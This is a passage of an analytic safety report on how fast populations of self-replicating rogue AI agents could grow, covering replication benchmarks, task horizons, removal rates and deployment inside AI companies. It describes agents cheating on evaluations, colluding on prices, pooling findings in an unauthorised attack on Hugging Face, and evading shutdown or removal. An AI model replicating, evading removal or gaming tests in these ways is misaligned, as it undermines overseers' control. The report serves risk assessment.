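The model tracks only the expected number of units, although a joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole population at once. With κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, a population at the critical size has an 80% chance of shrinking by 10% in an interval and a 20% chance of growing by 40%. The average change is zero, but repeated attempts at these odds usually shrink the population, by about 1.7% per interval. *Pushed beyond the brink*, a study of extinction, recommends using the geometric mean of growth when conditions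 fluctuate for the whole population. By that standard, the critical size in this example is about 1,900 instead of 463. Most populations of 1,000 would die out, but the few whose early attempts succeeded could become very large.

### Limits on money, computers and time

An agent could also earn money and rent computers instead of breaking into them, and its growth would then depend on its profit. Suppose a copy earns $120 a day, pays $100 a day for computing power and needs $1,000 to set up a successor. It can afford a successor every 50 days, so the population grows only if copies last longer than that on average. If more copies compete for the same work and earnings fall to $110 a day, they have to last more than 100 days on average. If earnings fall to $100, copies have no profit to spend on successors, so the population stops growing even if nobody removes any of them.

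The most capable models may also be the hardest to copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people who deliberately release self-replicating agents and agents that start replicating on their own. A rogue frontier system would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and it might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than a smaller model. These barriers reduce the rate at which new copies are added, but they could matter less if models got smaller or the hardware became more common.

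Deliberate release can sustain a population even when its reproduction number is below 1. Suppose people release one new copy every day, copies last 30 days on average and the reproduction number is 0.9. The population settles at about 300 copies. To get rid of it, someone would have to stop the releases as well as remove the copies.

*Dynamical models of ai governability*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, presents a model of whether people can keep control of the AI systems that build later AI systems. The model includes a similar inflow, in which cooperative systems accidentally produce some uncooperative ones. Under the group's central assumptions, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the AI work. The group calls for estimates of the reproduction numbers of uncooperative behaviours, including autonomous replication, because they would help determine one of the model's most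 important parameters.

The effect of removing copies depends heavily on whether the population has a critical size. Suppose defenders remove 99% of a population of 1,000 whose reproduction number is always 1.2. The ten remaining copies have a 16% chance of dying out. If they instead grow at the average rate, the population returns to 1,000 in less than two years, assuming copies last 30 days. Permanently raising the loss rate by more than 20% would be more effective, because it would bring the reproduction number below 1. But if a population has a critical size of 463, reducing it from 1,000 to 400 is enough to make it keep shrinking, at least on average. *Seasonal reproduction leads to population collapse and an Allee effect* mentions the same idea for eradicating pests.

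Defenders also have to know what they are removing and where it is. *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises by the research organisation RAND, included a simulated meeting of senior US officials about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also considers extreme responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world, including shutting down the internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude. These measures would themselves do enormous damage, which is a strong reason to act while the population is small.

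### How capable a replicating system would have to be

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from the team that became METR, defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a combination of four abilities. An AI system must be able to make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself there, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

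The definition leaves out the ability to escape from a developer because the team wanted to limit the risk even if someone leaked or stole the weights. In that case, the system would not need to escape. An assessor who relies on good security around the weights is therefore making a separate argument, which no longer holds once the weights have leaked.

The four abilities mostly concern adding copies, and having all of them doesn't guarantee that a population will grow. A system might earn enough to set up one successor, only for a security team to find both copies and shut them down. The research team's argument applies if the population does grow, because the risks from a system are much harder to limit once it has spread large numbers of copies outside human control.

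In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* cited METR for an estimate that autonomous replication would require a task horizon of weeks. GPT-5, then new, had a task horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success. Later models have much longer task horizons, so this comparison is out of date. It also concerns what one system can do alone. If collaboration works as Crawley and Tanaka assume, a large group might begin to grow before any member reaches the threshold by itself.

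*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) illustrates such growth with a fictional scenario in which a first wave of rogue AI systems appears in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a capable model. There are about 100,000 by November 2026, a million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. These figures imply a doubling time of about six weeks at first and around three months later, but they are not evidence that a real population would grow at that rate.

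The scenario is more useful for its account of how removal might fail. About 70% of the imagined agents in November are trying to make money, and 3% have destructive goals. Governments and AI companies concentrate on the most harmful ones, so most of the population faces less pressure. Cloud providers later have to check their customers' identities, but many agents get around the checks by hacking, using stolen identities or paying people to help. An assessor could reasonably doubt that the checks would fail so often. If the reproduction number were close to 1, even a modest increase in blocked rentals could turn growth into decline.

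## The agent's planning horizon and the assessor's

The calculations with POWER so far have assumed that the agent is exactly as patient as the assessor, because the formula uses the same γ to determine which policy is best for each goal and to weight the rewards that policy earns. An assessor who raises γ to cover a longer period therefore also makes the agent in her model more patient.

### A score with two discount factors

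The two jobs can have separate discount factors. Let γ_p be the one the agent plans with and γ_e the one the assessor evaluates with. For each reward function R, the agent follows the policy that is best for R at γ_p. Let V be the total reward this policy earns from state s, discounted at γ_e. The score is then

POWER(s, γ_p, γ_e) = (1−γ_e)/γ_e × the average, over reward functions R, of [ V − R(s) ]

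If γ_p and γ_e are equal, the score is ordinary POWER. If they differ, the score can't exceed ordinary POWER at γ_e, because no policy earns more at γ_e than the policy that is optimal for γ_e. So an assessor who doesn't know how patient the agent is can use ordinary POWER at her own γ_e as an upper bound.

The two-discount score is a special case of the variant that Turner and colleagues offer for imperfect agents. Their variant uses a function that takes a goal and a discount factor and returns the best policy the agent knows. They then value that policy at the same discount factor. But the function's output need not depend on the discount factor, and if it always returns the policy that is best for the goal at γ_p, the variant equals the two-discount score.

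Turner and colleagues give an example of an agent limited by ignorance. It can end up in any of five final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. An ignorant agent may find the hidden actions by exploring, whereas an impatient agent already knows them but prefers a nearer state.

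In the earlier comparison, one agent had three immediate options and the other had a 100-step building path to 1,024 options. Giving both opportunities to a single agent shows how much impatience matters. Once this agent starts building, it can't stop until the end.

With γ_p = 0.9, the 1,024 options have a weight of only 0.00003 at the start, so the agent values the building path at about 0.5, the average reward of the building states. The agent takes an immediate option for about 87% of goals. For the other 13%, all three immediate options are poor and the first few building states happen to have higher rewards. The agent then builds for those early rewards and ends up with 1,024 options, although they had almost no effect on its choice.

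As γ_e approaches 1, only the agent's final state counts. The agent earns 0.804 on average when it takes an immediate option and 0.999 when it builds, so its score is 0.868 × 0.804 + 0.132 × 0.999, or about 0.83. A patient agent picks the best of all 1,027 options and scores 0.999.

| Agent's γ_p | Score at γ_e = 0.9 | Score at γ_e = 0.99 | Score at γ_e near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.789 | 0.830 |
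| 0.99 | 0.747 | 0.805 | 0.905 |
| near 1 | 0.501 | 0.684 | 0.999 |

The patient agent comes last at γ_e = 0.9 because it spends the assessor's whole evaluation horizon building.

An impatient agent gives up a distant reward only if a nearer one is available. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place where it gets a reward of 1 per step. If γ_p is the agent's discount factor, it stays when ε is greater than γ_p^H. For a walk of 100 steps and γ_p = 0.9, a reward of 0.00003 per step is enough to make it stay. If ε is zero, the agent walks for any γ_p above zero.

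In the single-target pool, each goal rewards one state and nothing else. If the target lies at the end of the building path, the impatient agent still builds, because it gives the target a tiny positive value and everything else a value of zero. The impatient and the patient agent then have the same score as γ_e approaches 1. A real agent might still miss the path because it works with estimates, and an error of 0.0001 would hide a value of 0.00003. Denis shows that a nearly optimal solution can fail to find the best long-run behaviour even when the designer has chosen a suitable γ.

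### Is a short-sighted agent safe?

A developer might argue that a short-sighted agent won't reinvest money it could spend now, so its stock will stay small and never reach the danger threshold. The example gives this some support, especially if the agent has many attractive immediate options. With ten immediate options instead of three, an agent with γ_p = 0.9 would build for only about 0.2% of goals.

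This argument is about what the agent is inclined to do, but the assessor also needs to know what it is able to do. The agent can take the building path at any value of γ_p. The difference between 0.830 and 0.999 depends entirely on the agent continuing to choose as it does now.

An agent with a short planning horizon can still carry out a long plan if somebody else does the planning. If an operator adds 0.5 to the reward of every building step, the agent with γ_p = 0.9 and three immediate options builds for about 93% of goals instead of 13%, although it is no more patient than before. Employers do something similar when they pay monthly wages for work on a ten-year project. In principle this always works, because Turner and colleagues showed that a different goal can produce the same optimal behaviour at a different γ. A user with a year-long plan could also ask the agent for one day's work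 at a time.

A developer, or anyone who steals the agent's weights, can also retrain it. Memory is a separate problem. An agent that forgets everything at the end of a session may care a great deal about next month but be unable to continue a project. If its developer lets it keep notes, it can resume the project the next day with the same γ_p.

Some growth doesn't require a patient agent. A computer worm has no goals and doesn't plan, but it copies itself to the vulnerable machines it finds, and each copy does the same. Whether the worm population grows depends on its reproduction number, which is unaffected by γ_p. An AI agent might also copy itself because copying is a quick way to finish its current task, or because copying doesn't interfere with anything it cares about.

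Even where growth requires investment, an agent that plans only within short episodes can achieve long-term growth if its gains carry over from one episode to the next. Consider a trading agent whose developer rewards it for its account balance at the end of each day. The agent plans only for that day, but it starts each day with the previous day's balance. If it earns 1% a day, the account doubles every 70 days and grows a thousandfold in less than two years.

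In some cases none of this applies, and an agent's short planning horizon is a real reason to expect less growth. For example, operators might run the agent in a test environment that they wipe after every session, with no memory or account that carries over. They might also guard the weights well and give the agent only tasks unrelated to growth. If growing would also require the agent to give up rewards it could have now, an assessor can reasonably give its short horizon some weight. But most of the limit on growth comes from the wiping, which would also limit a patient agent unless it could get out. Nearly all of these conditions concern the deployment, so the assessor has to check them again whenever someone deploys the agent differently.

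She would also need evidence that γ_p is low. She could test this with a choice like the one in Denis's example. If an agent is indifferent between 0.35 per step now and 1 per step after a walk of ten steps, its γ_p is 0.35^(1/10), or about 0.9. But this estimate assumes that the agent discounts at a constant rate and understands the choice. An agent that recognised the test could also pretend to be impatient.

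### What METR's task horizon measures

METR's task horizon, which is measured in hours, is easy to mistake for one of these two horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives an agent more than a hundred software tasks, usually with six runs at each, and fits a curve for its chance of success against the time that skilled people need. The 50% task horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The people are professionals who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a newly hired expert could finish in two hours.

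An agent's task horizon doesn't determine γ_p. An agent could complete a 16-hour task because it was instructed to, while giving no weight to anything that happens afterwards. Another could care mostly about next year and fail at any task longer than ten minutes. The task horizon doesn't determine γ_e either, because γ_e depends on the period the assessor is responsible for.

By May 2026, measured time horizons had reached the limit of METR's task suite. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code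 that detailed the expected answer.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

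Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do, and that the gap is widening. That seems a fair criticism of reading the chart as a forecast for research. It may apply less to growth, because an agent that earns money or copies itself gets clear feedback on whether it succeeded, which makes the work more like METR's automatically scored tasks.

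### Failure rates and long projects

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The 50% task horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and the agent had to get every one right.

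In this model, an agent with a half-life of 16 hours has a 4.2% chance of failing each hour. It would be a serious mistake for an assessor to set γ to 0.958 per hour on that basis, which would give an effective horizon of about a day. γ can represent the chance of surviving another step, but an agent that doesn't survive has its run ended for good, whereas an agent that fails at a task can usually try again.

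METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. An agent's capital can grow through repeated short tasks like these. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its one-day jobs, gaining 2% of its capital when it succeeds and losing 1% when it fails. It has about one chance in a thousand of getting through ten days without a failure, yet its capital typically doubles every 142 days.

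The task horizon is more informative about projects whose parts depend on each other. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. If an agent's growth depended on such a project, perhaps a single difficult break-in, a short task horizon would give an assessor some reassurance.

How much reassurance a short task horizon gives depends on how quickly an agent's success rate falls on longer tasks, and Ord's model of this decline does not fit the data well. It predicts that an agent's 80% task horizon is about a third of its 50% task horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. OpenAI's agents also did better on longer tasks than the model predicts. Given their 46% success rate at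 one task length, the model predicts 21% (46% squared) for tasks twice as long, but they achieved 35%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve had fitted METR's data better, with a chance of success of

2^(−(t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% task horizon. If k is 1, this is the constant-rate model, and if k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, a constant rate gives a 0.1% chance of success, while k = 0.6 gives about 6%. An assessor who had relied on the constant rate would have underestimated the agent's chance of completing such a project by a factor of about 60.

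But the curve could have this shape even if every task has a constant failure rate. Suppose half of the tasks at every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. Because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half, average success is then 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks, close to OpenAI's figures. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest a mixture. Of the tasks near its task horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

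Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If each task has a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a two-hour task as to work for four hours without failing. The chance that two runs both succeed should therefore equal the average chance of success on tasks twice as long. If the failure rate falls during a task, the tasks with a matching success rate will be more than twice as long, and if it rises, they will be less than twice as long.

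In METR's data, Zhao found no model with good evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the results for most of the ten strongest models also pointed to a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The data also can't confirm the method's assumptions that runs of a task don't influence each other and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones.

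A rising rate might mean that an agent's mistakes accumulate during a task, or only that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete them. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao suggests that researchers cut the same task off at several lengths and run agents on each version repeatedly. Until someone does this, an assessor has little basis for calculating an agent's chance of completing a month-long project from its success at day-long tasks.

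## What tests of AI systems reveal about growth

Some tests come closer to measuring growth than METR's task horizon does, because the AI systems in them copy themselves or run a business. Such a test may measure a stock, such as the money an agent holds after a simulated year, or a single step of growth, such as whether an agent can set up one working copy. To find a growth rate, testers need at least two readings of the stock, far enough apart for losses to show. Nearly all the results below are stocks or single steps, so an assessor can't put them directly into the doubling formula.

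### Skills needed for copying

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, released RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new computers and keeping access to them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, but this score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt is enough for a score of 50%.

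Giving an agent ten attempts is fair if it can fail without consequences. But if a failure might alert someone who then shuts the agent down, its chance of success on each attempt matters more.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. This trend is not a growth rate, because it measures the ability of successive models and doesn't count copies.

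To copy itself, a system would also need these skills in sequence. With a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. In AISI's results, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves elsewhere and keep their access. Keeping access affects the hazard rate, but a success rate on such a task doesn't show how many days a copy would last. AISI warns that the tasks simplify real actions. At the time, it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

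### Copies that make further copies

In May 2026 the research group Palisade tested hacking and self-replication together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. With a single prompt, the researchers told an agent to break into a test server and install a working AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The researchers made the servers easy to break into, left out the defences a real company would have, and supplied hardware that could run the model.

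| Model | Release | Success when the model didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | not stated | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not stated | 33% | 27% |

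An assessor who wants to know what a model could do should use the third column, since users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request. The researchers found this with the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate in the table, 81%, but that rate couldn't compound. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. A hundred attempts by Opus would produce about 81 copies of Qwen. If each copy made one attempt on a similar server, at Qwen's own success rate of 19%, they would produce about 15 more. Opus could keep installing Qwen for as long as someone kept Opus running, but the number of copies it made would grow only linearly.

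The Qwen models copied themselves, and the researchers tested whether the copies could do the same. They saved the state of a server after a successful run and used that saved state to attack a second server, then repeated the process with a third. Excluding refusals, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. A chain of copies with one attempt at each step would therefore complete all three about once in 900 tries.

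The servers had different weaknesses at each step, so these rates don't show whether copies lose ability from one generation to the next. To find out, testers would have to give each generation the same server. The samples are also small. Nine successes in 47 runs at the first step are compatible with a true rate between 10% and 33%, and six in 94 at the third with a rate between 3% and 13%. The experiment does show that some copies worked well enough to make further copies.

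In another trial, the researchers started the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt and did not intervene again. It copied itself to the United States, that copy copied itself to Finland, and the next one reached India, where the researchers ended the trial. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. One successful chain can't give a success rate. If every step had the 33% rate this model achieved on the first test server, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries.

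Each copy in the chain had only one next machine to attack, so the number of occupied machines rose from one to two, three and four. If every copy had kept making new copies at the same pace, there would have been eight after three steps. A step took about 54 minutes on average, and doubling every 54 minutes for a day would give more than 100 million copies. Growth on that scale couldn't happen, because there aren't enough suitable machines. The time needed to set up a copy is therefore a poor substitute for a doubling time.

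The researchers expect finding suitable machines to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their agents never had to search, since each prompt named the target. The researchers also note that setting up a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That gap is worrying if a copy can find its next target immediately, but if the search takes a month, companies would usually have time to remove the copy before it spreads.

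### Copying while copies disappear

Nobody tried to remove the copies in Palisade's trials, but a test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) included losses from the start. Agents managed a service running on a cluster, a set of computers that share work, while an automatic process kept switching off instances of the service. The agents' instructions told them to keep the service available and didn't mention copying.

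An agent could respond by starting more instances in the same group, where the process would keep removing them, or by setting up a separate group that the process didn't touch. Only the second response counted as completing the task. The researchers tested 21 variants of models from 2024 to mid-2025. Eighteen started at least one new instance in some runs, but only seven ever completed the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest completion rate, at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. The later Claude Sonnet 4 reached 40%.

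Qwen2.5-72B started new instances in 80% of its runs but never completed the task. In one run it requested nine instances, and when the number fell, it requested nine again. This growth had no effect on the hazard rate. An agent that moves the service out of reach brings its hazard rate close to zero with only one copy. A constant discount factor γ would not capture this difference.

Some agents started far more instances than they needed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash started more than three instances in 80% of its runs but completed the task in only 20%. For an assessor, this may be a warning about careless use of resources, but the number of instances isn't evidence of compounding, because the cluster's software created them at the agent's command and a new instance didn't have to do anything to create the next. The losses were also artificial, since the researchers decided how often the process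 would remove an instance.

The May study required copies to make further copies but included no losses. Liu and colleagues included losses but didn't require further copying, and neither study estimated a doubling time. A test could do all three by letting several generations of copies run on a sealed network with many possible targets, removing copies at a known rate and counting the survivors each day.

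### Businesses run by AI agents

An agent running a business could grow by reinvesting its profits. Tests where agents run businesses last longer than the copying tests, but most record how much money the agent ends up with.

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Its score is its final net worth, made up of its cash, the money still in the machine and its unsold goods at wholesale price. Over five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, but even the best models sometimes sold nothing in a run, and every model eventually stagnated on average. An assessor who projected from the weeks when a model was selling well would have overestimated its final net worth.

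Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, followed this with a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

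Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a year-long contest between three models running vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If it started with $500, its balance grew about 22-fold, equivalent to doubling every 81 days. But a steady profit of about $29 a day would produce the same final balance.

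| Path to $11,182 | After 30 days | After half a year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady profit of $29 a day | $1,380 | $5,840 | $11,182 | $21,900 |
| Doubling every 81 days | $650 | $2,360 | $11,182 | $250,000 |

Both agents finish the test with the same balance, so the final balance doesn't show which agent's money compounds. That agent has less than half as much as the other after the first month, but would have more than ten times as much a year after the test ends.

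Steady profit is the more plausible path here, because each agent in the contest had only one machine. An agent can spend its first profits on stocking the machine better, but once the machine is full and the prices are right, more money doesn't produce more sales, so profits merely accumulate. The result also depended on the other agents, which could contact one another by email. They coordinated their prices at first, but then GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum it had proposed.

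Several newer benchmarks have the same limitation. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests in which an agent runs a supermarket, a single online store, a shop that sells across borders, or up to four online stores sharing a warehouse. It notes that such benchmarks judge an agent mainly by its accumulated economic outcome. The *AutoVend* benchmark examines how agents perform at different scales and over time. That is closer to what an assessor needs, since profits can compound only if a larger business earns more than a smaller one. She would still want to know whether an agent expands when it has the choice.

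Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested Claude in a messier setting, a real business. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, setting prices and managing stock. The shop lost money. Among other mistakes, employees persuaded the agent to sell metal cubes at a substantial loss. In a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Anthropic found that weeks with losses had largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits the improvement to stronger models and a more elaborate software set-up, and mentions new locations in New York and London.

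The expansion from one city to three happened because staff asked for the new locations, not because the agent had saved its profits and decided to expand. Similarly, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents made all the business decisions, such as what to stock and how much to charge, but Andon Labs installed the machines and could provide physical work for a fee. A doubling in the number of machines would therefore have reflected Andon Labs' plans as well as the agents' success.

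METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. In four runs the model made nothing, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Few other tests with real money have let the agent choose its own business.

Four days is a short time, though. An agent that earned 10% a month would make only about $64 on $5,000 in four days, and a new business often earns nothing in its first week. The result is good evidence that this model couldn't make money quickly. It is much weaker evidence of what the model could earn in a year, and no evidence of whether it would reinvest the profits.

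### Agents that pool their findings

Most of these tests involved few agents. In July 2026 a much larger group attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

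A test of one agent could have shown whether it was able to break into a company alone, and might have shown whether it would go beyond its assignment for a better score. It couldn't have shown what happens when a thousand other agents can use what one agent discovers.

Suppose an attack requires three discoveries in sequence, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone succeeds, on average, once in a million attempts. Even among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that any succeeds is only about 0.1%. If the agents share each discovery as soon as one makes it, the group almost certainly succeeds, because the chance that all 1,200 miss any given discovery is about six in a million. Running the one-agent test 1,200 times would therefore not have revealed the danger.

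Real agents are less independent than this. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and fail in the same places, so a thousand of them may make far fewer discoveries than a thousand different people would. The incident shows that pooling can happen on a large scale, but it involved only one group size. Crawley and Tanaka's model of a critical population depends on how success changes as a group grows, so applying it would require comparing groups of several sizes.

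The count of 700 participants is also a stock. The group grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI was already running, so it couldn't have grown beyond about 1,200 without obtaining more computing power. An assessor could estimate how fast the group grew from the times at which agents joined. But that would only measure how fast agents joined one attack, which may be much faster than they could acquire new machines.

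The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. If a population of agents doubled every day, a week's delay would leave 128 times as many to remove.

### Unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

A few months before the attack, METR had studied whether agents inside AI companies could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

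According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one robust to a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power, although agents often cheated or overstepped their limits to finish a difficult task.

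METR found that agents could obtain a small initial stock of resources, but it did not measure how fast that stock would grow. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. The foothold he identified would have been enough to run about one copy of a leading model, according to 80,000 Hours. He estimated that a model trying to achieve anything significant would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most, and that staff could then undo most of what it had done.

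This estimate is the closest figure to a hazard rate in these studies. The hazard rate would be about 33% per day if copies lasted three days on average, and about 7% per day if they lasted two weeks. However, the estimate is one person's judgement about one company, and it concerns a model that takes many actions. A copy that did very little might last longer, but a population trying to grow would have to be active, and a single investigation could remove all its copies at once.

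METR also found that agents were strong at work where they could easily check their progress and weaker at tasks requiring stealth or strategic judgement. This fits AISI's evaluations, in which models were better at getting computing power than at keeping it, and the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which most models could start new instances but few could protect them from removal. Up to early 2026, models seem to have been better at adding copies than at preventing losses.

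This pattern is somewhat reassuring, but it could change quickly. Claude Opus went from 6% to 81% in Palisade's test in nine months, and models could conceivably improve in a similar way at avoiding losses. Conclusions from February and March 2026 may not apply to models released since.

### The missing quantities

The existing tests provide only some of the quantities that an assessor needs to calculate growth.

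| Quantity | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt to copy succeeds | 0% to 81%, depending on the model, on servers without defences |
| Time to set up a copy | 30 to 60 minutes |
| How often a copy finds a suitable machine | Not measured: the testers supplied the machines |
| Hazard rate | One researcher's estimate for one company, and a removal process that testers designed |
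| Return on capital | Final balances in simulations, and no profit in four real runs of four days |
| Fraction of profits reinvested | Not measured in the single-machine tests, which leave little to reinvest in |
| Effect of group size on success | OpenAI's results for groups of up to 16, and one incident with about 1,200 agents |

The two gaps in the evidence about copying are large enough to determine whether a population of copies would grow or die out. Suppose that copies of the larger Qwen model last two weeks on average and succeed on 19% of the suitable machines they find. If a copy finds one such machine every hour, it sets up about 64 successors before it disappears. If it finds one a month, it sets up about 0.09 successors on average, and the population soon dies out. The population stays the same size if each copy finds a suitable machine every 2.7 days, but no test has yet measured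 how long that search would take.

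## Choosing a horizon for a safety measurement

Even with good estimates of an agent's stock and growth rate, an assessor has to decide how far ahead to look. She could use the agent's planning horizon, the time until she can next assess the agent and step in, the time the agent needs to reach the danger threshold, or the undiscounted limit. She could also report scores for many horizons instead of picking one. These options are easiest to compare on agents whose futures we know in advance.

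### Five candidates and three agents

In this example, the danger threshold is a million copies. One agent has a fixed stock of 1,000 copies. Another has ten copies and doubles every 30 days, so it reaches the threshold after 498 days. A third can run two million copies for one day because of a mistake in a cloud provider's settings. The provider then closes the account, and the agent has nothing.

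Each agent plans one day ahead. The next assessment is 90 days away, and stopping an agent takes another 30 days. The table gives the average number of copies over each horizon and the highest number reached. The fixed stock is 1,000 throughout.

| Horizon | Doubling stock, average | Doubling stock, highest | One-day window, average | One-day window, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (planning horizon) | 10 | 10 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
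| 120 days (next assessment plus intervention) | 54 | 160 | 17,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 498 days (doubling stock's time to threshold) | 87,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Undiscounted limit | the assumed ceiling | the assumed ceiling | 0 | not counted |

The averages are misleading even when the horizon is right. Over 498 days, the doubling agent averages 87,000 copies, less than a tenth of the threshold it reaches at the end of that period. POWER is also an average over time, so it has the same weakness. The assessor should also report the highest level the agent can reach within whatever horizon she chooses.

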